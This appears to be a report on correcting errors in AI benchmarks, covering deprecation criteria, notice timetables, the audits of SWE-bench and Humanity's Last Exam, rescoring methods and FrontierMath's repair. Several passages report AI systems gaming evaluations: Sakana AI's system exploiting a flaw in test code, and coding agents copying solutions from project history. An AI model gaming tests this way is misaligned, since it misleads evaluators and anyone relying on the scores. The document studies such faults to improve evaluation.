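These objections are mostly about how prominently the evaluator announces small changes, and a low threshold for publishing corrections doesn't require a prominent announcement for each one. Small corrections can go into a dated monthly list with old and new scores, while changes to a ranking or conclusion get their own notices. A fixed cut-off, such as one percentage point, would be simpler to apply, but it would treat a model that leads by 20 points the same as one exactly on a safety threshold.

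### Retiring a benchmark

By deprecation, San Joaquin and colleagues mean that people should stop using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. They give seven criteria:

- **saturation:** models score so close to the maximum that further gains reveal little;
- **contamination:** models have memorised test material;
- **statistical bias:** an unbalanced test rewards a shortcut, such as always giving the commonest answer;
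- **a high annotation error rate:** too many labels or answers are wrong;
- **task obsolescence:** the task is solved or no longer relevant;
- **invalidated assumptions:** the test simplifies real use in a way that no longer holds;
- **semantic drift:** the meaning of the task or its labels has shifted over time.

Only the annotation errors and some cases of statistical bias are evaluation bugs. A saturated benchmark can have a perfect answer key, and its old scores remain correct after it is retired. A maintainer can also retract a bad set of scores, repair the grader and keep the benchmark in use. Retiring a benchmark is therefore no substitute for a notice about past results. When OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, readers still needed to know how to interpret the scores they had already seen.

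San Joaquin and colleagues allow for partial deprecation, in which the maintainer repairs or removes the bad part, and full deprecation. They set no numerical thresholds and expect precedent to build up as it does in case law. Their sample reports, which apply invented decisions to real faults, show how much discretion this leaves. One report calls for the "partial" deprecation of SWE-bench, the coding benchmark from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified, although annotators had filtered out 68.3% of the samples they examined. The deprecation would take effect six months after its announcement. That delay is reasonable for a saturated test, whose users need time to switch, but not for a test with wrong answer keys, which mislead people from the first day.

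The proposal is most useful on who should decide whether to deprecate a benchmark. Maintainers may want to protect their reputation, developers have little reason to drop a test on which they do well, and some benchmarks have no maintainer left. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups put a benchmark on a deprecation list. The maintainer could appeal to a named contact, with a timeline for an answer, and could propose a partial deprecation instead. San Joaquin and colleagues also want independent experts on a review board. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could then refer the case to others, though the paper reports no trial of the proposal.

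### The National Academies' timetable

Journals are slow to correct errors. A 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports* claimed that an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea (בליזובסקי, 2026). The journal published a critique of errors in the paper's data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the paper until April 2025, more than two years later.

That month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise on science policy, published *Corrections and Retractions*, a report on such delays. Its timetable starts when an editor learns of a concern. The editor should assess the concern within four weeks. By 12 weeks, the journal should have published a final or interim notice, or be in the process of making a decision. It should have resolved most cases by 25 weeks, though complex ones may take longer.

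Nobody knows how far journals are from meeting these targets, because they rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that the National Academies want journals to start disclosing this. The available figure, about 2.4 years, is the time from publication to retraction.

COPE has no such deadlines. Its guidance asks for notices "as soon as possible", and its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed varies too much to set a figure. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has found many problems that led to retractions, thought this too vague and wanted notices within a few weeks of a decision. Chescheir later sat on the committee behind the new timetable, according to the National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*. The timetable meets her objection by accepting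 an interim notice at 12 weeks, so journals can tell readers about a hard case before resolving it. However, a journal whose decision is still "in process" at week 12 can meet the target without having told readers anything.

### Should evaluators move faster?

Evaluators should warn readers much sooner than 12 weeks, mainly because benchmark scores go out of date within months. Suppose use of a score halves every eight weeks and someone reports a fault on the day of publication. About 16% of the score's total use will have happened by week two, and about 89% by week 25. The eight weeks are an assumption, and a score that enters a safety case or a long-term trend will stay in use longer, but a notice on the journals' timetable would come too late for most readers of an ordinary leaderboard.

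Medicine had a similar problem during the pandemic. *Correction of scientific literature* (Besançon, Bik and colleagues, 2022), written by four researchers with experience of reporting errors, describes the Surgisphere affair, in which a COVID-19 study based on a non-existent database changed treatment policy almost overnight. The retraction was quick by the usual standards but far slower than the change in medical practice. The paper proposes an expression of concern within days of a serious, verifiable report, and a limit of 90 days to highlight the concern publicly, contact the authors, and obtain and publish their response.

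An evaluator can also investigate faster than most journals because it often has the outputs, the grader and the analysis code, whereas an editor has to write to authors and wait. But rerunning long agent tasks is slow, experts have to reread disputed questions, and many benchmarks belong to small academic groups without paid maintenance staff. A rushed correction can also introduce a second wrong score.

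The deadline for a warning should be shorter than the deadline for the corrected numbers. A workable target would be one week to assess a report, two weeks to publish a final or interim notice, and eight weeks to resolve most cases. An evaluator that needs longer should say so publicly and give a new date. Nobody has tested these deadlines, and they may be too short for volunteers. They may also be too long when a company is using a test to decide whether to release a dangerous model. In that case, the people making the decision should hear of a credible fault the same day.

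### Reliability before blame

The National Academies advise editors to review a paper's reliability separately from the institution's misconduct inquiry, which considers intent and guilt. Editors and institutions should share what they find. In its 2025 guidance, COPE similarly tells editors not to delay a retraction because an institution has not finished its investigation or the authors are uncooperative. Grey welcomed this but wanted a clearer statement that editors can usually act without waiting.

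A notice can tell readers whether to use a score, which is mainly what they need to know, before anyone settles who was at fault. Otherwise, an evaluator might spend months establishing whether a contractor was careless or a developer knew of a loophole. Separating the two questions also makes it easier to admit mistakes. 文 reports that Randy Schekman, who chaired the National Academies' committee, wants to lower what he calls the huge psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes.

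Questions of blame need not delay a withdrawal much, as a case from February 2025 shows. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had announced a system that writes programs for graphics chips, and claimed that it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users tried the published code and found that some of it was slower than advertised. Within days Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test code, apologised, and said it would revise its paper and results.

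Sakana's speed-ups were unreliable because of a flaw in the part of the test that was supposed to check whether the programs worked. This could happen without anyone at Sakana acting dishonestly, but readers could not tell the real gains from the false ones. The proposed procedure therefore calls for retracting the headline claim, then republishing if some gains survive a sound test. A correction with a smaller number would have been wrong at that stage, because Sakana did not yet have a number it could trust. The withdrawal was quick partly because the published code let outsiders find the fault almost immediately.

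### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Evaluators will have more trouble when experts disagree about whether there is a fault. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. The questions went through several stages of review, but reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Question writers also had to show that leading models got their questions wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that test easily.

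In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found published evidence that directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key named an element that is predicted to be a solid, and only five atoms of it have ever been made. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

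About two months later, the maintainers revised their preprint. In their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They added that the rate on the health-focused questions would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The rule for counting disagreements therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%, although the two teams also reviewed different sets of questions.

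The maintainers defended 18% as typical of difficult expert benchmarks and pointed out that doctors often disagree about complex cases. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks their exam is unusually bad, but it doesn't justify trusting the scores. The exam's own instructions asked for questions with one objectively correct answer, and a question fails that standard if qualified experts cannot agree on the answer, even if the answer key is right.

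The choice of notice hardly depends on which figure is better. FutureHouse named specific questions and cited literature against them, so its report was credible enough to justify an expression of concern about chemistry and biology within two weeks. The maintainers' own figure of 18% was then enough to act on. Faulty keys can cause right answers to be marked wrong and wrong ones to be marked right, so the limit of 2f applies, and in theory even a 36-point lead in these subjects would not be secure. Real changes would almost certainly be far smaller, but separate chemistry and biology scores don't deserve much trust until someone repairs the keys. The maintainers should have withdrawn any such scores and put a warning on the overall ones. Neither check covered mathematics or the humanities, so neither could justify retracting the whole exam.

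Doubts about some questions may never be resolved. *HLE-Verified* still lists 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, as uncertain after verification and revision. Settling them would require unusual assumptions, authoritative outside references, knowledge beyond the project's scope, or agreement between experts who now disagree. The evaluator can publish scores with and without these questions and leave the warning in place.

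### Early warnings that prove wrong

An evaluator that warns within two weeks will sometimes raise a false alarm. COPE accepts this, since an expression of concern can properly end with no change to the article. But a developer can lose customers over a false alarm about a benchmark score, and many people who saw the warning will miss the later notice that the score was correct.

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm of leaving readers unwarned if it is, and C the harm of a warning if it isn't. Warning is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is greater than C/(C + H). If a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as silence about a real fault, the evaluator should warn readers once it thinks the fault is at least 20% likely. Nobody can measure C and H precisely, but the formula shows why waiting for near-certainty is usually a mistake. It also shows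 why the evaluator should try to make C small, which it can do by naming the affected scores instead of a culprit and by withdrawing a mistaken warning as prominently as it issued it. Epoch AI, for example, issued an early warning about its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, before it had final results.

The National Academies planned to release their own report on corrections on 19 November 2026, but paused publication because of errors in its references. בליזובסקי reported that the magazine *Science* had found sources that looked fabricated. Four days later, the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) said that the cited publications were real and relevant, but that some authors' first names were wrong. Staff had added references during revisions after peer review, and nobody had done the required final check.

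The report came out on 24 November after a five-day delay, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed it as "re-released after corrections". The pause was sensible because the suspected problem, fabricated sources, would have undermined the report. It took a check of every citation to establish that the errors were wrong first names, which did not undermine it.

### When details would give away the answers

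Publishing a faulty task with its corrected answer can spoil the task, even in a public benchmark, because the answer may end up in the next model's training data. Publishing details of a flaw in test code is also risky, because other evaluators may be running the same code and will need time to fix it.

The need to keep test questions secret can justify shortening a notice, but it seldom justifies delaying it. The evaluator can publish the number of faulty tasks, their subject, the direction of the error and the list of affected scores without revealing any questions. It can show the full tasks to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement and name the reviewer. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each original and repaired task, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the file's contents. When the evaluator retires the benchmark, it releases the files so that anyone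 can check them against the hashes and see whether it described the fault honestly.

If other evaluators need time to fix shared test code, the evaluator can warn them privately and wait until an agreed date to publish the technical details. It can still warn the public before then that the scores are unreliable. If only a handful of private tasks are faulty, it may be simplest to retire them, publish them in full beside the corrected versions, and write replacements.

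## Finding the affected results and rescoring them

A report of an evaluation bug usually concerns one task, but other tasks may have the same error. For example, someone might tell the maintainer of the bookkeeping benchmark that one answer key wrongly counts invoices by payment date, and the contractor who wrote that key may have written thirty others. Before publishing corrected scores, the maintainer has to find any other faulty tasks, work out which published results the faulty tasks affected, and rescore those results.

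### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that OpenAI then ran to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real software problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's fix. OpenAI had selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three experts reviewed each one.

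For the audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be so flawed that even the best model or programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In one task, taken from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three problems that the original programmer fixed, but the tests check all three.

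59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. That would require 297 flawed tasks, including 215 that o3 solved consistently, which is very unlikely if the flaw is a test that rejects correct solutions. OpenAI had said that the percentage applied to a subset, but a reader in a hurry could miss it. "At least 82 of 500 tasks" would have been harder to misread.

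In the same post OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It then audited that one too, and published the results on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. This time OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286:

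- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI retracted its recommendation four and a half months after making it. Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply.

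The two reviews differ by 49 tasks, enough to matter when a few points separate the leading models. An evaluator in this position should publish both labels for every task instead of a single rounded percentage, so that others can rescore under the stricter or the more lenient judgement. The engineers confirmed 87% of the flags, so the filter rarely raised false alarms. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they don't show how many faults it missed.

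### Wrong answers that pass

OpenAI's first audit started from tasks that a model often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that are too lenient, because a task doesn't attract attention when a model passes it with an incomplete fix.

An evaluator that reviews only failures can also make its scores less accurate. Suppose the bookkeeping grader wrongly failed a model on eight tasks and wrongly passed it on eight others. The errors happen to cancel, so the model's published score of 124 out of 200 (62%) is correct. If the evaluator reviews only the failures, it finds the first eight errors but misses the other eight, and wrongly raises the score to 132, or 66%.

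The published figures for SWE-Bench Pro show that models passed many of the broken tasks. The top score was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, as the agents counted, then only 531 were sound, and the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", meaning tests that don't fully check the requested feature. The agents put the figure at 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. A model could also have guessed an unstated requirement correctly, or already known the answer. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and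 the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it.

Auditors should look first at passes on tasks they believe are impossible. Each such pass means that the auditors were wrong about the task, the grader is too lenient, or the model had information it should not have had.

They should also check a random sample of passes. If a share q of all passes is false, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is roughly (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, so a team that reviews 60 random passes and finds no false ones can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all passes are false. This takes much less work than reviewing every task and, unlike a review of suspicious tasks, supports a claim about the whole benchmark.

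### Finding faulty tasks from the pattern of results

Reviewing thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. Truong and colleagues proposed a statistical method for this in *Fantastic Bugs*, which Stanford AI Lab summarises. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then calculate three statistics:

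- **Item–total correlation** measures whether models with high overall scores tend to pass a given question.
- **Tetrachoric correlation** measures how strongly success on one question goes with success on another.
- **The scalability coefficient** also compares questions with each other, by measuring how consistently models that pass a harder question pass the easier ones.

If a single average score fairly summarizes ability, none of these relationships should be negative. Suppose the strongest models all answer 24, the key says 26, and a few weak models get 26 by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The models marked correct on that question then tend to have low total scores, so the method flags the question.

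Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and asked experts to examine the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On one benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid, which makes the method very useful to a team with time to read only 50 questions. But 84% is the highest of the nine results, and it measures precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty, rather than how many faulty questions remain. On GSM8K, where annotators had already identified 88 invalid questions, each of the three statistics found many of them early and then few more. The three found different questions, and none found all 88.

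The method also needs results from many models, which the maintainer of a new or private benchmark may not have. It cannot assess a question that every model fails, because scores that are all zero have no correlation with anything, and a wrong answer key on a hard question can easily make every model fail. It may also flag good questions. If a bookkeeping benchmark includes two questions on Norwegian tax law, a weak model that happens to know the subject could pass them while stronger models fail.

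People still have to decide whether a flagged question is wrong. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exam questions, a native speaker found questions that depended on cultural norms instead of logic. Scanning software had also misread some characters, such as the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three. Truong and colleagues say non-native speakers often can't see such problems, even with translation tools.

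Another language model can do a first reading. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions in GSM8K with their keys and some sample answers, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were invalid. Human reviewers judged about 30 of the 100 invalid, and in 93% of those the fault was in the grading. A reviewer who read only the questions and keys would have missed nearly all of these questions, so the maintainer needs to audit the models' answers as well as the tasks.

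Maintainers can get some outside help. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as an auditing initiative to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Even carefully built benchmarks need such checks. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2 received an average of three hours of human review, according to Gabor, yet the maintainers' own list of faults had 21 entries. Wang and colleagues tested their AI auditor against that list.

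### Tracing the results that depended on a faulty task

An evaluator with a list of faulty tasks can search its records for scores that included them. For each published score, it needs a record of the model and its settings, the date, the versions of the benchmark, harness and grader, and the result on each task. If it kept only the overall percentage, it cannot tell whether the model passed or failed the faulty tasks.

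Evaluators change benchmarks more often than readers realise, so anyone tracing a fault in one version needs version numbers to identify the scores that came from it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five changes between November 2025 and January 2026, each with a new version number. The first gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Epoch AI then reran only some recent, high-performing models, so scores obtained under the two limits could appear in the same list.

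The recorded settings can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) includes a note that the researcher meant to run GPT-5 32 times at its "high" reasoning setting, but a bug in the evaluation software caused it to run at "medium". On the standard harness, GPT-5 scored 27% at high and 25% at medium, and the note explains why the conclusions would probably have been the same. Such errors are easier to trace if the harness records both the settings the researcher requested and those the model received.

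Other people's results are harder to find. Some organisations run the benchmark themselves. The Center for AI Safety, for example, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track that benchmark with its own uniform test setup. OpenAI ran FrontierMath with a different harness from Epoch AI's and may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A maintainer can regrade such results only if the other organisation saved its outputs and agrees to share them.

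Other publications copy benchmark scores or combine them. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, republished FrontierMath scores for readers who may never visit Epoch AI's site. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into one scale. A fault in any of them can affect the index, and someone who finds a wrong number there may not know which benchmark caused it.

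Replacing one component can change the ranking in a whole index. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied the right solution from a project's history instead of solving the task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Its 11-point rise combines the effect of removing SWE-Bench Pro with the effect of adding DeepSWE. To separate the two, Artificial Analysis would have had to publish the index with SWE-Bench Pro removed and nothing added.

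Recommendations and decisions can also depend on scores. For example, a developer may have relied on a benchmark in a safety assessment, which a search of leaderboards won't reveal. The evaluator should ask the developers it works with about this before looking for copies of the scores on websites, because a wrong decision about releasing a model is worse than an outdated chart.

An evaluator will not find every use of a public benchmark, but it can publish the faulty tasks' identifiers and the repaired grader so that anyone who has saved their outputs can rescore their own results. If the tasks are private, the evaluator would have to offer to do the regrading itself.

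### Choosing how to rescore

The evaluator can drop a faulty task or repair it. If it repairs the task, it can regrade the models' saved outputs or have the models attempt the task again.

Whether to regrade the saved output or rerun the model depends mostly on whether the fault could have affected the model's work. If the fault was in the answer key or in a script that ran after the model had finished, the saved output is still a fair attempt at the task, and regrading is enough. If the evaluator has to change the instruction, the files, the tools or the time limit, the model attempted a different task and has to be rerun. If the harness showed the model its test results while it worked, a repair to the tests also calls for a rerun, because the faulty tests may have led the model to abandon a correct solution.

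| Method | When it fits | Cost | Main risk of bias | Comparison with other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | The task cannot be repaired, or some models cannot be rerun | Very low, if results for each task exist | The remaining tasks may be easier or cover less | Good, if every model loses the same tasks |
| Repair and regrade | The fault is in the key or grader | Low, plus expert time | The new grader may also be wrong | Best, since the outputs are the same |
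| Repair and rerun | The fault is in the instruction, files or harness | High for long tasks | Chance, changed models and selective reruns | Good among rerun models, weaker with old scores |

#### Dropping tasks

Dropping faulty tasks is the quickest method, but it can be unfair if the evaluator has audited only some models' failures. Suppose two bookkeeping models each passed 124 of 200 tasks. Overly strict tests wrongly failed model A on ten tasks and model B on ten others, and each model passed the ten tasks that the other was wrongly failed on. The evaluator reviews only A's failures and drops the ten faulty tasks it finds. A now has 124 passes out of 190, or 65.3%, while B loses ten passes and has 114 out of 190, or 60.0%. The models performed equally well, but their scores now differ by more than five points because the evaluator reviewed only A's failures.

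If it had found and dropped all twenty tasks, both models would have scored 114 out of 180, or 63.3%. Repairing the twenty tasks would have given both 134 out of 200, or 67.0%. Dropping the tasks ranks the models correctly here but gives lower scores than repairing them, because it discards tasks that both models could do.

Removing the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would cause the same problem. OpenAI found them among tasks that o3 often failed, so removing them would help o3 and models that fail in similar ways. A fairer audit would start from tasks that any of several different models failed.

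Dropping faulty tasks also changes what a benchmark measures. Complicated tasks are more often faulty because they have more to specify and check, so the remaining tasks may be easier on average. The evaluator should compare the dropped tasks with the rest by subject and difficulty, and repair the dropped ones if they make up most of a category.

#### Regrading

Regrading changes only the grader, so any difference between the old and new scores comes from the repair, not from chance. The evaluator can also regrade thousands of models at little cost.

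In February 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, corrected the mathematics scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The grader had been marking correct answers wrong when models did not write them in the expected form. The company replaced the faulty part of the grader with a new tool, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The average mathematics score rose by more than four points, and the order at the top changed. No uniform adjustment could have fixed the ranking, because the error affected some ways of writing an answer more than others.

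A new grader needs testing too, especially if it is a language model. Researchers cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by editing 647 problems (14.6%) and setting aside another 247 that did not suit grading by exact answer. They then graded five leading models on the remaining 4,181 problems with two judges, Omni-Judge (which came with the original benchmark) and GPT-5 mini. The choice of judge changed both the scores and the ranking. People examined cases where the judges disagreed on sound questions and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them.

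This shows that repairing the problems was not enough. The 96.4% error rate for Omni-Judge applies only to the disagreements, because people didn't check the other answers. The check also couldn't reveal answers that both judges had marked wrongly. An evaluator that replaces its judge should have people grade a sample of the disagreements, where errors are most likely, and a smaller random sample of the agreements.

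#### Rerunning

Rerunning is the only fair way to score a model on a task whose instruction or environment has changed. It also takes the most work of any method, though the evaluator normally needs to rerun only the repaired tasks. If six of 200 tasks were repaired, that is about 3% of the original work. If a harness fault affected every task, the evaluator needs to rerun them all.

The evaluator must rerun every repaired task, including those the model passed, because rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 20 repaired tasks, and it passed ten the first time. If the evaluator keeps those ten passes and reruns only the ten failures, the model will pass about five more, and its score on these tasks will rise from 50% to about 75% with no change in ability.

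Retrying a run that crashed is different, as long as the crash was unrelated to the quality of the model's answer. When Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2, the service hosting the model produced many errors, so Epoch AI took a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems and retried those until they all completed. It reported a larger standard error for this model. A random sample would also be a reasonable compromise for an evaluator that cannot afford to rerun a whole benchmark.

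A provider may have changed a model since the first test without changing its name. If possible, the evaluator should rerun the exact dated version it first tested. Otherwise, it should rerun some tasks the error didn't affect along with the affected ones. A large change in scores on the unaffected tasks would suggest that the model or the harness has changed.

#### Models that nobody can run again

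Developers often withdraw old models within a year or two, and evaluators then can't rerun them. If the fault was in the grader, an evaluator can regrade saved outputs instead, so it should keep outputs for at least as long as it publishes the scores.

If the fault was in the instruction, the evaluator can still score every model on the tasks that were sound. Suppose a withdrawn bookkeeping model passed 124 of 200 tasks, including two of the six faulty ones. It then passed 122 of the 194 sound tasks, or 62.9%. The evaluator can also give limits for its score on the repaired test, which would be 61% if it failed all six repaired tasks and 64% if it passed them all. With a range this narrow, readers lose very little by not having the exact score.

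It is probably best to publish two scores. The first covers only the tasks that were sound from the start and is reported for every model, so readers can follow progress over time. The second covers the full repaired benchmark and is reported only for models that the evaluator could regrade or rerun. Scores from the faulty version should never appear in the same ranking as scores from the repaired one.

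### How Epoch AI rescored FrontierMath

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. All but twelve are private. Models submit each answer as a short Python function, and a script compares the function's output with the answer key.

When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had fatally ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key or checking script. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but used 10% in its analysis to be cautious.

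*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found two more faulty problems in Tier 4 while testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five models gained credit. The other had a mistake in the problem itself, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it.

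The 10% cut-off was a reasonable way to save work, because a model below it could have missed at most one pass out of 48 private problems, or about two percentage points. Epoch AI stated the rule in its changelog and named the models whose scores had changed, so readers could judge whether the cut-off was reasonable. It also corrected a misprint in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the misprinted version, but Epoch AI left their scores on it unchanged because the public problems are only illustrations.

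On 11 May that year, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning about a much larger problem. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's questions. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

It released version 2 on 12 June, 32 days later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records what it did with each group:

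| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In total, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, or 42% of the original benchmark, which was six times its first estimate. The 2% figure from October included only known errors that had not yet been fixed, and such a count can be far below the true number when an expert needs hours to check a single answer. The final figure was also higher than the one-third figure in Epoch AI's early warning, so the warning had not exaggerated the problem.

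Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them. Dropping all 147 would have shrunk the benchmark to 203 problems. Epoch AI kept the version 1 page online, with "old" in its title, and linked to it from the new changelog.

The effect on scores was large. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were "higher across the board" and that rankings were similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. On version 1, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap reflects both a newer model and a repaired test, so it does not measure how much the errors had lowered scores. A direct measure would compare one model's scores on both versions, which the announcement did not do.

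Repairing 42% of the FrontierMath problems barely changed the ranking, while repairing a much smaller share of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom to second place. The difference is probably due to the kind of fault. A wrong answer key in FrontierMath fails every model that finds the right answer, so it lowers all the scores. A grader that rejects answers because of how they are written can repeatedly fail one model without affecting the others. The number of faulty tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change.

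Besides scores, the errors affected an estimate of how many problems were out of reach for models. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted the Tiers 1–3 problems that any model had solved in any run. The total was 165 of 290, or 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that repeated attempts would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

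Version 2 implies that about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors, which leaves 57% sound. Since models had solved 57% of all the problems, the number of sound problems still unsolved must have been about the same as the number of faulty problems solved. For 20% to have been out of reach, models would have had to solve nearly half of the faulty problems. That is possible if many of the faults were ambiguities that a model could resolve by guessing, but it is a much stronger assumption than the original analysis needed. Epoch AI's list of affected results should include this estimate, although a search for old leaderboard scores would not have found it.

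## Measuring how much the error changed

After rescoring, the evaluator has to report how the new results differ from the old ones. The change in the average score is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the ranking changed. A bug can lower every score by five points without affecting the ranking, or lower the average by only half a point and put the wrong model first. No existing rule specifies which figures to report, so the selection below is a proposal, though the calculations are ordinary statistics.

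A larger invented benchmark has 500 coding tasks, 60 of which turn out to be faulty. Model A passed 360 of the 440 sound tasks and 20 of the faulty ones, so the evaluator published a score of 76.0%. Model B passed 366 sound tasks and 4 faulty ones, for a score of 74.0%. The evaluator announced that A was the best model it had tested.

### Limits before rescoring

Repairing 60 tasks may take weeks, but the evaluator can calculate limits on the repaired scores as soon as it knows which tasks are faulty. If m of the n tasks are faulty and a model passed s of the sound ones, its repaired score is between s/n, if it fails every repaired task, and (s + m)/n, if it passes them all. That gives 72.0% to 84.0% for A and 73.2% to 85.2% for B. B's lead over A is between (s_B − s_A − m)/n and (s_B − s_A + m)/n, or −10.8 to +13.2 points.

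Either model could come out ahead, so the evaluator can no longer support the result it announced. It should publish an interim notice that gives the limits. Sometimes it can narrow them. If the fault could only reject correct answers and the evaluator regrades saved outputs, every answer that passed before will still pass, so A can't fall below 76.0% or B below 74.0%. These minimums don't hold if the evaluator reruns the models, because a model can fail a task it passed the first time.

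The limits also cover outcomes that nobody expects, such as A failing all 60 repaired tasks while B passes all of them. A better guess at the final scores is the pass rate on the sound tasks alone, s/(n − m), which is 81.8% for A and 83.2% for B. This guess assumes that the faulty tasks will be about as hard as the others once repaired, and it will be too high if the faulty tasks are also the complicated ones.

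### Changes in scores and ranks

Suppose the unit tests were at fault, and the evaluator repairs them and regrades the saved outputs. A now passes 45 of the 60 faulty tasks, and B passes 50. A third model, C, had passed 340 sound tasks and 25 faulty ones, and now passes 48 of the 60.

| Model | Published | Limits before rescoring | Faulty tasks dropped | After repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
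| A | 76.0% | 72.0–84.0% | 81.8% | 81.0% | +5.0 points |
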